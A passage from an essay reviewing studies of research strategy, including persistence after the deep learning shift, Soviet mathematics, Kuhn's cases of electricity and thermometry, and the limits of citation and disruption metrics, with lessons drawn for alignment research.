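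*Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2026) follows 5,359 researchers through this change, using their papers from 2003 to 2022 at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. All of them had published at one or both conferences between 2003 and 2012.

The team used a language model trained on scientific papers to turn titles and abstracts into vectors, so they could measure how closely people kept to their earlier work. They compared each person's papers in a given year with that person's earlier papers at the two conferences, drawing equal numbers from each set. The persistence score runs from 0 to 100 and averaged about 41. It depends on methods as well as subjects, so someone who applied a neural network to a problem they had long studied would count as having moved away from their earlier work.

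The team measured output by the number of papers a person published at the conferences each year. They measured impact by the papers' average citation rank, from 0 to 100, among papers from the same conference and year. They then fitted a model of the form

impact = a × persistence + b × persistence × after + controls + person effect + year effect

where "after" is 1 from 2013 onwards and 0 before. The person effect removes stable differences between researchers, such as talent, and the year effect removes changes that affected everyone. In effect, the model compares a researcher's more persistent years with the same researcher's less persistent ones. The controls cover the previous year's performance and the number, standing and familiarity of coauthors.

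For impact, a was −0.002 and b was −0.177, so persistence had almost no association with citations before 2013. From 2013, ten extra points of persistence were associated with a citation rank about 1.8 points lower, roughly a fall from the 50th percentile to the 48th. They were also associated with 0.28 more papers a year, compared with 0.23 more before 2013. Bao and colleagues call the loss of impact a rigidity penalty. The penalty is small, and persistence and the controls together explained only about 3% of the variation in impact that remained after the person and year effects.

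The team also looked for a best level of persistence after the change. They divided the scores into ten bands and compared each with the 30–40 band. Four of the bands show the pattern:

| Persistence | Citation rank | Papers a year | Chance of reaching the top 10% for impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20 | +2.9 | −0.19 | +3.4 percentage points |
| 30–40 | baseline | baseline | baseline |
| 50–60 | −3.0 | +0.54 | −5.0 percentage points |
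| 70–80 | −6.9 | +1.81 | −7.4 percentage points |

As persistence rose, output increased and citation rank fell, with no best point in the middle. The number of papers multiplied by their citation rank also increased with persistence. Researchers therefore had a reason to persist if they wanted a large body of moderately cited work, and to move if they wanted one outstanding paper.

The harm from staying very close to earlier work is better established than the benefit of moving very far from it. Few researchers had scores below 20, so the gains in the top row of the table could be due to chance.

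The association with output may be partly an artefact of the measure. Someone who publishes five papers in a year leaves a fuller record of their interests than someone who publishes one, so their work that year may look more like their earlier work even if their interests have changed just as much. Two alternative measures of persistence gave similar losses of impact, 2.3 and 2.6 percentile points for a difference of one standard deviation, but the gains in output were 0.25 papers a year on one measure and only 0.08 on the other.

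The data could also understate how much output people lose by moving. They include only years in which a person published at the conferences, so they leave out any year someone spent learning new methods without publishing.

### Who stayed put, and who disappeared

Researchers tended to stay closer to their earlier work after a productive year. Each extra paper in the previous year was associated with about 3.2 more points of persistence. Researchers in larger teams and those with long-standing collaborators also persisted more. Citations had a much weaker link to persistence, as a rise of 50 percentile points in the previous year's impact was associated with less than one extra point.

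Bao and colleagues suggest that prolific researchers had the most output to lose by changing. But this analysis covers all 20 years, so it shows who tended to persist in general, not who resisted deep learning.

Persistent researchers might have lost citations only because their topics went out of fashion. To test this, the team sorted papers into 30 topics and ranked each paper against others on the same topic in the same year. The penalty shrank by about a fifth, so fashion seems to explain some of it but not most. But with only 30 topics for the whole field, a single topic could include both old and new methods, and readers may have preferred the new ones.

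The most adaptive researchers may also have sent their best work elsewhere, especially to ICLR, a conference that deep learning researchers founded in 2013. Adding ICLR papers to the analysis reduced the penalty for ten points of persistence only slightly, from 1.8 to 1.5 percentile points.

People who left are harder to account for. In 2012, 1,398 members of the group published at NeurIPS or ICML, but only 588 did in 2015. Those who stopped for good tended to be more junior, less productive and less cited. After the team adjusted for these differences, earlier persistence did not predict who would leave.

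Bao and colleagues then estimated what the penalty would have been if the leavers had stayed. It would have been slightly larger if the leavers had kept their earlier level of impact, and it would have disappeared if they had had no impact at all. The team considers the assumption of no impact extreme, partly because other researchers continued to cite the leavers' earlier papers. But those citations don't show what the leavers did next, or whether some tried deep learning and failed.

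In another check, the team matched 926 researchers who were highly persistent after 2013 with 926 less persistent researchers who had similar records before then. The persistent researchers published 0.84 more papers a year. Their impact was about one percentile point lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This test is less sensitive because it gives each person a single label for the whole decade.

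The evidence for the penalty therefore comes mainly from comparing different years of the same career. These comparisons can mislead if people move when they have an unusually good idea, because the idea could explain both the move and the citations.

### New results from Soviet mathematics

Rapid change can also favour specialists. In *Creativity at the Knowledge Frontier*, Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili (2019) studied what happened when the collapse of the Soviet Union gave mathematicians elsewhere access to decades of unfamiliar work. The Soviet government had restricted travel, foreign publication and contact with foreign colleagues. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck for 20 years on a problem about how organised sets become disorganised. Nobody he asked in America could help, but a Soviet colleague told him that Soviet mathematicians had worked on such problems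 a lot.

Soviet mathematicians were further ahead in some subfields, such as integral equations and Fourier analysis, than in others. This allowed Teodoridis and colleagues to compare subfields that received many new results with those that received fewer. They studied 6,358 non-Soviet mathematicians from 1980 to 2000, and measured the breadth of each person's work before the collapse with

diversification = 1 − √(s₁² + s₂² + … + s₃₃²)

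where each s is the share of the person's papers in one of 33 subfields. Someone who published in only one subfield scores 0, and the team called these people specialists. Someone with ten papers split evenly between two subfields scores 1 − √(0.25 + 0.25), or 0.29. Generalists had to score above 0.290, so a "generalist" might have worked in just two branches of pure mathematics.

The team measured output by counting each paper as one plus the number of citations it received. After 1989, specialists' output relative to generalists' fell 22% in the less affected subfields. The change was 83% more favorable to specialists in the most affected subfields, which implies that their relative output there rose about 42% (0.776 × 1.831 = 1.42).

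Much of this relative gain came from generalists doing worse. Compared with similar people in the less affected subfields, generalists in the most affected ones produced 37% less after the collapse, while specialists produced 16% more. Specialists also attracted more collaborators relative to generalists, so some of their advantage may have come from other people's help rather than from absorbing the new results faster.

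This is better causal evidence than the machine learning data because the mathematicians did not choose when the Soviet results would arrive. Specialists and generalists showed no sign of diverging in this way before 1989. The results were similar when the team matched specialists with generalists who had comparable publication records. They also held in Japan, where there was no documented immigration of Soviet mathematicians, so competition for jobs is unlikely to explain them.

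Teodoridis and colleagues doubted that their findings would extend to scientific revolutions. They suggested that if a discovery undermines a field's foundations, specialists' methods may no longer give them an advantage. The Soviet work, by contrast, added results that specialists could combine with what they already knew.

### Outsiders after the death of a leading scientist

Expertise can also lose some of its influence while a field's methods stay the same. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) examined subfields of biomedicine after 452 eminent scientists died while still active in research. They chose biomedicine partly because its researchers had long worked within a settled framework.

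They defined each subfield as the papers that PubMed, a database of biomedical research, lists as related to one of the star's recent articles. They compared 3,076 of these subfields with 31,142 similar ones whose stars were still alive. After a star's death, publications by the star's collaborators fell by about 21% relative to the comparison subfields, while publications by everyone else rose by about 9%. After five years, the rise made up for the fall.

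The new work was cited unusually often. Among papers by people who had never collaborated with the star, the number in the most cited 1% rose by about 38%, while the number in the least cited quarter did not increase. Most of the growth came from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its central topics but drew on more recent research and on sources outside it.

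Few of the stars could have kept outsiders out directly. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on panels that reviewed National Institutes of Health grant applications, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues found that more outsiders entered after the deaths of the most accomplished stars, and concluded that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge them. Fewer outsiders also seemed to enter where the star's collaborators held influential positions, although many of these differences were not statistically clear.

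This is good evidence that a star scientist's death opens a subfield to outsiders. But the study counts only published papers, so it leaves out people who tried to enter and failed.

Bao and colleagues suggest that a change of methods can create an opening for newcomers, much as an established researcher's death can, because it makes established researchers' expertise less valuable. They did not test this directly, because they followed only people who had published before 2013 and did not measure how newcomers fared.

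### How the findings fit with the pivot penalty

The studies seem to conflict partly because they measure distance differently. Pivot size depends on which journals and conferences a paper cites, while persistence depends on the wording of its title and abstract. A researcher who switched from kernel methods, an older family of statistical techniques, to neural networks could therefore have a low persistence score but a small pivot. The papers that Bao and colleagues counted as the most adaptive also appeared at conferences where their authors had already published. Researchers may therefore do badly when they leave a research community but well when they change methods within it.

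The outsiders in biomedicine may not have moved far either. The average subfield contained only about 77 papers when the star died, so a biologist who had never published in it could still have read most of the same journals. None of these studies calculated pivot sizes for its own researchers, so how much of the conflict this explains is unknown.

The two studies also make different comparisons. Teodoridis and colleagues compared narrow researchers with broad ones, measuring breadth before the Soviet results arrived, while Bao and colleagues compared researchers who stayed with those who moved, measuring movement before and after AlexNet. An expert in Fourier analysis who rebuilt their work around Soviet theorems would be a specialist in the first study but might score low on persistence in the second. Both sets of results are compatible with the view that knowing one subject closely and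 changing methods when better ones appear is a good strategy.

Another possible explanation is that the mathematicians' tools still worked while many machine learning researchers' tools did not. This seems plausible, but neither study measured whether a person's skills were still useful. Some earlier training remained useful in deep learning, which still depends on optimisation, probability and linear algebra. Bao and colleagues note that the people who moved furthest may have been those whose skills transferred best. If so, a researcher with less transferable skills would gain less from moving as far.

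Some evidence suggests fundamental knowledge transfers well. *Asymmetric Impact of Basic Scientists during Applied Shift* (Kaku, Bito et al., 2025) classified scientists as basic or applied from their first ten papers. Papers with at least one basic scientist as an author were 38% more likely to reach the most cited 1% than comparable papers without one, and the advantage extended to applied research. Applied scientists brought no similar advantage to basic research. But the study compared teams, not people who changed methods, and stronger students may be more likely to start in basic science.

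Some machine learning researchers also benefited from staying in their area because the field moved towards it. Only 65 people in Bao and colleagues' group submitted papers to the first ICLR, but they accounted for 77% of the papers it accepted. Over the next decade, the topics at NeurIPS and ICML became more like ICLR's. The team found that researchers whose work before 2013 was slightly closer to deep learning than the median published about 0.16 more papers a year after the change than those whose work was slightly further away, though their impact was not clearly higher.

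Someone who worked on neural networks while they were unpopular, and continued afterwards, would have a high persistence score. The average penalty therefore combines people whose methods became popular with people whose methods fell out of use, so it may understate the loss to the second group.

The machine learning data rule out stable differences in ability as the cause of the penalty, and they suggest that the popularity of topics explains only part of it. They can't show whether the rest came from obsolete skills or from the preferences of reviewers and readers, who may have cited deep learning papers more even when older methods were equally good. They also can't show why most researchers moved only moderately. Researchers may have been balancing output against impact, or may have wanted to move further but lacked the time or funding to retrain.

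### How long researchers had to decide

Bao and colleagues also estimated the association between persistence and impact separately for each year, using 2012 as the baseline. The estimates showed no clear trend before 2013. The penalty was close to zero from 2013 to 2015 and then tended to grow, reaching 2.8 percentile points per ten points of persistence in 2022, the only year in which the difference from 2012 was statistically clear.

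Researchers may therefore have had a few years to watch deep learning develop before using older approaches began to reduce their citations. But each of the early estimates could be off by more than two percentile points in either direction. The estimates also don't measure another disadvantage of waiting, which is that someone who started learning the new methods in 2016 was competing with people who had used them for years.

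People who waited could at least see how neural networks performed on ImageNet, a test that other researchers recognised. Many alignment researchers lack such a test, so the first sign that their method has been overtaken may be that papers using another method attract more attention. That would also happen if the other method were only fashionable.

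## How fields have acquired their first shared methods

A field without shared methods first has to create a test like ImageNet. Citation data show little about how this happens because they depend on journals, and *The Route to Normal Science* links the founding of specialist journals to a field's first paradigm. Evidence about the period before that paradigm comes from historians' close studies of a few cases.

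### Electricity and the Leyden jar

Kuhn's best-known example is the study of electricity before about 1750. Early in the century, Hauksbee produced electric light by spinning glass cylinders, and found that a cylinder emptied of air glowed when placed near a spinning one. The discovery attracted wide attention, but *Progress in Electricity from Gilbert and Von Guericke to Franklin*, an older popular history, reports no great advance for about 25 years. Stephen Gray then discovered that some materials conduct electricity.

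Kuhn counted almost as many theories of electricity as there were leading experimenters, of whom he named seven. He sorted the theories into three broad groups, and supporters of each tended to overlook what their theory didn't cover. For example, a rubbed glass rod attracts chaff, which then bounces off. Hardly any early account mentions the bounce, because it looked like a mechanical rebound rather than electrical repulsion.

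One group thought of electricity as a fluid that runs through conductors, and several of its members tried to collect the fluid in a bottle. In the 1740s, at least two people independently produced the Leyden jar, a glass vessel that stores charge and releases it in a single strong shock. Kuhn thought that someone exploring at random might never have found the jar. The fluid theory gave its supporters a reason to try the experiment that other groups didn't have.

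Benjamin Franklin began experimenting in 1746 and concentrated on the jar almost from the start. By 1747, he had proposed that every object normally contains a certain amount of one electrical fluid. In his theory, an object with too much fluid is positively charged and one with too little is negatively charged. Charging a jar adds as much fluid to the inside as it removes from the outside, and the glass keeps the two apart. A person who touches both sides provides a path for the fluid to return and feels a shock. The nineteenth-century historian Whewell noted in *History of Electricity* that William Watson had a similar idea at about the same time.

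The main rival theory came from the abbé Nollet, the most influential electrician in continental Europe. Nollet knew the jar well, and *Sparks and Lightning* describes how he used several to shock 180 soldiers at once to entertain the king. He believed that every charged body sends out one stream of fluid, which carries light objects away, and draws in another, which carries them towards it. He objected that Franklin's theory had no truly physical causes, since it explained effects by a surplus or shortage of fluid rather than by matter in motion.

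Franklin's theory also had a known failure. It couldn't explain why two negatively charged bodies repel each other, since both are short of the fluid that was supposed to do the repelling. Kuhn nevertheless considered the explanation of the jar the most effective argument for the theory. Some older electricians converted, and most of the next generation started from Franklin's ideas. Nollet held out, and Franklin wrote that Nollet "lived to see himself the last of his Sect" apart from one disciple. Franklin had won the dispute, so he may have exaggerated Nollet's isolation.

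People took Franklin's side for personal and philosophical reasons as well as for the evidence. Riskin's *Poor Richard's Leyden Jar* describes how the naturalist Buffon had Franklin's letters translated into French in 1752. Buffon was quarrelling with another naturalist, Réaumur, who was Nollet's patron, so a victory over Nollet would also count against Réaumur. Buffon also disliked mechanical explanations, and Franklin's theory suited his view of nature.

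Electricians could share Franklin's framework while disagreeing on some questions. In 1759, Robert Symmer proposed that there were two electrical fluids instead of one. Electricians remained divided but soon decided that no experiment could distinguish the two versions, and both sides carried on with the same research. With a shared framework, they could study a few effects in much more detail. People who measured electrical forces with ordinary balances had found no simple pattern, but Coulomb found one after he built equipment to measure the force between small charged points. According to Kuhn, the design of that equipment depended on assuming that particles of electrical fluid act on each other at a distance.

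*Fluids and forces in eighteenth-century electricity* (2002) concludes that scholars now see Franklin's ideas as one stage in a long evolution rather than a revolution. If that is right, a single impressive result may have mattered less than Kuhn thought. Either way, the case gives little support to the view that success requires long expertise, because Franklin was a newcomer who dug into a device others had discovered.

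### Thermometers that disagreed

In electricity, one school's theory won. Thermometry reached a shared method differently, according to the philosopher Hasok Chang's book *Inventing Temperature* (2004). Around 1700, instrument makers filled thermometers with air, alcohol, mercury or linseed oil, and divided their scales into anything from 50 to 300 degrees, as *Eighteenth-Century Development of Temperature Scales* describes. They also disagreed about fixed points, which are events that are supposed to always happen at the same temperature. NYU's course notes on Chang's book, also titled *Inventing Temperature*, list 22 choices of fixed points from about 1600 to 1771, including melting butter, deep cellars, blood heat and the hottest water a hand could bear.

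Boiling water was a popular fixed point for thermometers, but it turned out not to have a single temperature. When the Royal Society appointed a committee on the problem in 1776, the boiling points marked on the best thermometers differed by several degrees Fahrenheit. Jean-André De Luc suspected that dissolved air made water bubble too early, so he spent four weeks shaking a flask of water almost constantly to remove the air. The water then reached 112.2°C before it boiled explosively.

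Henry Cavendish proposed measuring the steam above the water instead. De Luc doubted that steam could be any steadier than the water that produced it. But in 1842, François Marcet found that water boiling at over 105°C produced steam only a few tenths of a degree above 100°C. Scientists still disagreed about what made water boil. In the 1880s, John Aitken showed that even the steam point was reliable only because ordinary air contains dust. By then, researchers had used a sound standard for about a century without knowing why it worked.

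Early thermometer makers also had to choose a fluid. If a mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer agree at water's freezing and boiling points, the alcohol one will read only 44°C when the mercury one reads 50°C. To decide which is right, someone would have to know how each fluid expands with temperature. But they couldn't find that out without a thermometer they already trusted.

De Luc tried to escape this circle by mixing water. If every degree takes the same amount of heat, then

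temperature of mixture = (hot mass × hot temperature + cold mass × cold temperature) / total mass

and equal amounts of water at 0°C and 100°C should give 50°C. De Luc used a scale on which water boiled at 80 degrees. When the calculated temperature was 40, mercury read 38.6, alcohol 33.7 and a thermometer filled with water 19.2. He concluded that nature had provided mercury for making thermometers.

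The calculation assumed that water always needs the same heat to warm by one degree. John Dalton and René-Just Haüy both rejected this because they thought heat was a substance stored in matter, but they disagreed about how matter stored it. Dalton's theory implied that the mixtures were hotter than De Luc had calculated, while Haüy's implied that they were colder. According to NYU's notes on a later chapter, theories of this type also led to estimates of absolute zero (about −273°C by the modern value) that ranged from −600°C to −14,000°C in the work of Lavoisier and Laplace alone.

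In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault found a test that did not depend on any of these theories. He argued that thermometers of an accurate type must at least agree with each other. He therefore varied details that should not matter, such as the glass around the mercury, and recorded these readings in °C:

| Air thermometer | Mercury in crystal | Mercury in ordinary glass |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150.40 | 149.80 |
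| 250 | 253.00 | 250.05 |
| 350 | 360.50 | 354.00 |

At the highest temperature, the two mercury thermometers differed by 6.5°C. Two air thermometers filled to different densities never differed by more than 0.3°C in a test up to about 340°C. Regnault decided to use only air thermometers above 100°C.

This did not prove that air thermometers were correct, since instruments can agree and all be wrong. The test could also have given no answer if several types had passed but disagreed with each other, or if none had passed. Granados Mateo explains in *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026) that Chang sees this progress as "epistemic iteration", in which scientists start from standards they can't fully justify and use them to build better ones. Regnault even used mercury thermometers to make a small correction inside his air thermometer. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed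 an absolute scale based on one theory of heat and revised it when that theory changed. His later work with Joule connected the scale to real gas thermometers.

People who persisted and people who switched both contributed. De Luc studied boiling water long enough to discover how erratically it boiled. Daniel Fahrenheit switched from alcohol to mercury, which doesn't cling to glass, and produced a well-matched pair of thermometers in 1714, according to the American Physical Society. Historians differ on which steps mattered most. *History of 'temperature'* (2020) finds that the thermometer's invention had little effect on what people meant by temperature.

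Alignment researchers may be able to use Regnault's approach even if they can't agree on what alignment is. They could check whether a test for deception gives the same result when they change details that shouldn't matter, such as the wording of a question. If the result changes, the test is unreliable whichever theory they hold, though a consistent test might still measure something other than deception.

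### Galileo's telescope

Researchers sometimes have to persuade others to trust a new instrument before they can explain how it works. When Galileo took his telescope to Bologna in 1610, the scholars there were sceptical. Leverage Research, a group that studies how sciences begin, considers their doubts reasonable because few people understood the optics, the image was small and unsteady, and only one person could look at a time.

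Astronomers also found it hard to check each other's observations because every telescope was handmade. In 1643, Antonius Rheita announced new moons around Jupiter and Saturn. When others could not see them, he replied that their telescopes were too weak. The dispute lasted until 1647, when Johannes Hevelius, who claimed to have a still more powerful telescope, persuaded astronomers that the moons were distant stars. By then, the telescope had attracted users because it sometimes showed more than the naked eye could. They gradually learned to grind better lenses and communicate their findings more clearly. As in thermometry, people improved the instrument by using it while some doubts about it remained.

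### Explaining a framework or solving a rival's problem

Alignment researchers have drawn different lessons from Kuhn. In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, John Wentworth compares the field to optics before Newton. He says alignment researchers have no shared frames (ways of setting up the problem), so they must put a lot of effort into explaining their frames, tools and strategy. He thinks this discussion is a necessary step towards a paradigm.

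Thomas Kwa argues, based on his reading of Kuhn, that a paradigm wins by solving problems that people from other schools already consider important, not by researchers explaining their frames to each other until they settle on an average. He suggests asking people whose approaches differ widely, such as Nate Soares, Paul Christiano and Jan Leike, which problems matter, then working on those problems with one's own methods. He adds that researchers first have to develop their methods far enough to solve something.

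The history of electricity research mostly supports Kwa. Kuhn noted that most electrical experimenters read each other's work, yet their theories had little in common, so knowing their rivals' frames did not make them converge. The Leyden jar produced a striking effect that every school had reason to explain, and Franklin explained it. But nobody could have found this problem by asking the rival schools in 1730, because the jar did not exist yet. It came from people who followed an idea that other schools did not share.

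Wentworth also has a more specific proposal, which is closer to Kwa's view. *Open Problems Create Paradigms* argues that a well-written open problem can serve much of the function of a paradigm. A good write-up defines the problem, explains why it is valuable and hard, and gives newcomers somewhere to start. It also creates a reward for solving the problem, because people will admire a solution if they all know that the problem is important and difficult. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) is one recent attempt to set out such problems. It reviews questions that the subfield might benefit from prioritising.

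The hardest part is defining a problem so that anyone who understands it can recognise a solution. Wentworth imagines showing 50 researchers a proposed solution to a problem in embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about. He doubts they would agree on whether it solved the problem. He also warns that researchers may gain more status from problems that are easy to explain than from more valuable ones.

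Regnault's work fits this proposal well. Its main contribution was a standard that people with different theories of heat could all apply, and the choice of instrument followed from that standard. Kwa's advice also depends on such standards, since rival schools won't be impressed by a result they don't recognise as a success. The two views differ most on what to do when no standard exists. Wentworth would have researchers explain their frames and define problems, while Kwa would have them look for problems the schools already agree on. Jha and colleagues' three conflicting aims for alignment suggest that such problems may be rare, at least across the whole field.

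On Wentworth's view, a researcher can spend years developing one unusual frame but also has to make it understandable to outsiders, and the field needs some people to write problems rather than solve them. On Kwa's view, a researcher needs broad knowledge of what other schools care about but can keep one set of methods. This resembles the expeditions in Shi and Evans's data, in which specialists did well by publishing far from their usual audience. Neither view implies that researchers should change methods often.

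### Objections to the label

Some critics doubt that alignment researchers should rely on Kuhn. They object that the evidence for his stages consists largely of case studies he chose. A better test would be to define "paradigm" and "normal science" precisely enough to measure, then check whether fields since the 1960s have followed the pattern. Critics also point out that physicists were trying to discover how the world works, while alignment researchers are trying to build something safe. Alignment researchers may agree on that aim and disagree only about how to achieve it. Their theories may also turn out to be messy, like much of biology, so no simple law may ever unite the field.

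Kuhn did not apply this pattern to mathematics and astronomy, whose first paradigms are prehistoric, or to fields such as biochemistry that arose by dividing and recombining mature specialties. Parts of alignment may resemble biochemistry, because their researchers trained in machine learning, mathematics or neuroscience and brought those methods with them. *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* makes this case for interpretability. If it is correct, the early electricians are a poor model for interpretability researchers, who can start with borrowed methods and look for where those methods fail.

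Borrowed methods may still be inadequate. *mech interp lacks good paradigms* gives the example of someone who studies a physical system without the right concepts. They find a quantity that rises both when the system gets warmer and when two separate gases mix, and conclude that it represents two unrelated things. A physicist would recognise it as entropy, a single quantity. More measurements of the same kind might not reveal the mistake.

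Another objection is that "preparadigmatic" describes a community rather than the problem of alignment. An alignment researcher from outside effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of this research, reports seeing the label almost only in that movement's forums and courses and in closely related ones. Elsewhere, the researcher says, people choose an existing framework and use it to design safety mechanisms. The researcher adds that funding for preparadigmatic work gives people a reason never to settle on a method. In its extreme form, the label implies that all existing frameworks are hopeless, which also gives people an excuse not to read anyone else's results.

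This is one reader's impression, not a survey, and a description can be accurate even if only one community uses it. But if researchers get more recognition for proposing a new frame than for testing an old one, that incentive may keep the field exploring rather than focusing.

### Histories of successful fields

These histories show that a shared method can come from one school's striking result, as in electricity, or from a test that needs no shared theory, as in thermometry. They can't show how often either route works, because historians usually choose fields that succeeded. Leverage Research does this deliberately, starting with a well-functioning science and working back to its first discoveries, because early research is hard to judge in any other way.

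Neither Kuhn nor Chang compared successful fields with a matching set of failures, though Kuhn mentions astrology, which was once part of astronomy and survived in growing isolation from science. Suppose that in 20 young fields, one school devoted itself to a puzzling device, and that only two of those fields became sciences. Someone who studied only those two would conclude that devotion to a puzzling device is how sciences begin, because they would never see the 18 fields in which it led nowhere.

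A stronger study would list young fields at a given date, record how their members divided their effort, and follow all of them, including those that failed. Its findings still might not transfer well to alignment. Electricians could feel whether a Leyden jar worked, and Regnault could read two thermometers side by side. Alignment researchers want to know how future systems will behave in situations nobody can yet observe, so they may have to choose a method before they see a comparably clear result.

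## Whether citation records can identify breakthroughs

Historians of electricity can tell which early experiments mattered because they know what came later. People who compare research strategies across millions of papers mostly rely on citations instead. Their studies share several weaknesses, which don't all bias the results toward the same strategy.

### Projects that never became papers

Citation databases contain only work that somebody published. Suppose that a field starts ten risky projects and ten safe ones, with these invented results:

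| | Ten risky projects | Ten safe projects |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 2 | 8 |
| Unpublished | 8 | 2 |
| Total citations | 60 | 96 |
| Citations per published paper | 30 | 12 |
| Citations per project started | 6 | 9.6 |

Safe projects do better in the bottom row, which is the relevant one for a researcher deciding what to start. Among the published papers alone, risky work earns two and a half times as many citations.

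Hill and colleagues' preprint data only partly solve this problem. People write a preprint only when they have something to report, so the data still omit projects they abandoned earlier.

Focused work can also fail without producing a paper, as when a mathematician spends three years on one hard problem and gets nowhere. So we can't assume that counting the projects missing from citation records would always make exploration look worse.

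Studies of whole careers have a similar gap, because they usually include only researchers with many papers or decades of work. If exploring early makes careers more erratic, it may produce a few stars and drive other people out of research. A sample of long careers would include the stars and leave out most of the people who quit.

### Who chooses each strategy

Able people may also prefer one strategy for reasons unrelated to whether it works. Suppose that 200 researchers write one paper each. Half of them are very able and have a 10% chance of a hit whichever strategy they choose, while the rest have a 4% chance. If 60 of the able researchers explore but only 20 of the others do, explorers will have a hit rate of 8.5% and everyone else 6%. Exploring has no effect in this example, but it seems to help. If people mostly explored because their first topic had gone badly, exploring would instead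 look less effective than it is.

The pivot and deep learning studies reduced this problem by comparing papers by the same person, which removes lasting differences in ability but not temporary influences, such as an unusually good idea that leads someone both to move and to write a successful paper. In the hot-streak study, Liu and colleagues tested several rival explanations and concluded that none alone could account for the start of a streak, which leaves open the possibility that several together could.

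Events that researchers did not choose, such as retractions, the arrival of Soviet mathematics and the deaths of leading scientists, give better evidence about causes. But each is evidence on a narrower question than whether to explore. For example, a researcher whose work relied on a newly retracted paper is in a different position from one who is free to stay with a topic or leave it.

### Popular topics and slow recognition

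A paper can receive many citations simply because many people work on its topic. If 2% of later papers on its topic cite it, it will receive 100 citations on a topic with 5,000 later papers and 4 on a topic with 200. Most studies compare papers within a field and year, but that doesn't remove this difference if both topics are classified as machine learning.

Judging breakthroughs by citations favours people who enter a topic just before it becomes popular, whether they had an original idea or just good timing. It also disadvantages small alignment agendas, since a dozen researchers can't give each other many citations however good their work is.

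Novel work is also recognized slowly. Wang and colleagues found that highly novel papers gained a significant citation advantage only in the fourth year, so counting citations for too short a period will undervalue them. But longer counts are hard to use in a young field. Uzzi et al. counted citations over eight years. An analyst who did the same for alignment at the end of 2026 could include only papers from 2018 or earlier, and would miss nearly all research on large language models.

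### What the disruption index counts

The disruption index is supposed to separate papers that replace earlier work from papers that add to it, which total citations can't do. The score is D = (A − B) / (A + B + C), where A is the number of later papers that cite the work but none of its references, B is the number that cite the work and at least one of its references, and C is the number that cite only the references.

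The score depends heavily on the reference list. Imagine a paper that cites two specialist articles. Seven later papers cite it, and two of these also cite one of the specialist articles. Three other papers cite only the specialist articles. Now suppose that the author had also cited a famous textbook, which one more of the seven papers cites, along with 40 papers that have no other connection to the work. Or suppose that a database loses the reference list altogether. The same piece of research would get these scores:

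| References in the database | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two specialist articles | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0.30 |
| Two specialist articles and a textbook | 4 | 3 | 43 | 0.02 |
| None | 7 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

The textbook makes the paper look almost completely ordinary, and the database error makes it look as disruptive as a paper can be.

Both problems matter to the well-known claim that science as a whole is becoming less disruptive. Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, analysed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents and found that average disruption had fallen over about six decades. Critics replied that authors now cite more sources, which can lower scores in the same way as the textbook does. They also argued that databases more often lack the references of older papers. Papers with missing references receive the maximum score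 by mistake, which makes the past look more disruptive than it was.

*Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) defends the finding against the objection about missing references and lists dozens of other studies that support it. Some of these studies don't rely on citations between papers. For example, Copara and colleagues measured the disruptiveness of biomedical concepts and found a decline in every broad category. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues used economic data, such as the rate at which new firms enter markets.

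This makes it less likely that missing references explain everything, but the studies don't all support the same claim. Copara and colleagues covered only 2014 to 2021, so their data can't confirm a decline that began in the mid-twentieth century. Fewer new firms may reflect changes in regulation or competition rather than in research. Another study found that large teams tend to build on existing ideas and have become more common. If that explains the decline, it may come from a change in who works together, even if individuals are as adventurous as before.

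A researcher choosing between strategies doesn't need to know whether the long-term decline is real. Comparing papers from the same year avoids much of the dispute, because they were written under similar citation habits. But newcomers to a topic may still score higher than specialists simply because they don't know its standard works.

### When the measures disagree

Citations and disruption often rank papers differently. *Breaking down the relationship between academic impact and scientific disruption* (2023) compared the two measures within the careers of 27,598 computer scientists and 34,527 physicists who had each worked for at least 20 years. A scientist's more disruptive papers tended to receive fewer citations, but their most disruptive papers were well cited.

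The two measures may therefore give fairly similar scores to exceptional papers but different scores to ordinary ones. If so, average scores are a poor guide to breakthroughs, because they mostly reflect ordinary papers.

Whether scientists appear to become more or less innovative with experience also depends on whether a study measures new links between ideas or disruption of established ones. Steimer (2026), in *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age*, reports that older scientists find more creative links between previously unconnected work but are less likely to replace established ideas.

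*Experienced scientists make fewer breakthroughs, but their discoveries last longer* (Daily Baltic, 2026) describes a study of lasting breakthroughs that covered more than 206,000 scientists and 11 million papers. A lasting breakthrough is one that later researchers cite in place of older sources and that is not quickly forgotten. In medicine, sociology, physics, biology and chemistry, the chance of making one rose with experience. It fell in mathematics and computer science, the two fields in the study closest to much of alignment research.

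Daily Baltic also describes the finding as a higher chance that an experienced scientist's breakthroughs will last, which doesn't mean that experienced scientists produce more lasting breakthroughs. Suppose 100 papers by young scientists include ten disruptive ones, two of which last, while 100 papers by older scientists include five disruptive ones, two of which last. The older scientists' breakthroughs are twice as likely to last, but both groups produced the same number of lasting breakthroughs.

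Reputation may explain part of the difference. Among breakthroughs of a similar level, those by older researchers later received more citations, social media discussion and large grants. The study suggests that these advantages helped the discoveries last. An equally good discovery by a young researcher might therefore fade because nobody powerful promoted it.

The study also found that scientists who had published more were better at making lasting discoveries than others at the same career stage. Practice may explain this, but able people may simply publish more. Among 362 Nobel laureates, groundbreaking papers appeared early in their careers and the prizewinning discovery came years later. This fits the view that people need time to develop an idea, but it doesn't show whether they spent that time on one topic or several.

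Some evidence supports using lasting disruption as a measure. *The critical role of persistent disruption in advancing science* (2025) uses a similar concept, counting a disruptive paper as persistent if the papers that cite it do not disrupt it in turn. Such papers were more likely to win awards and receive many citations. Awards are a useful check because they depend on expert judgement as well as citations, but prize committees also notice papers that are already famous.

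### Whether hot streaks are disruptive

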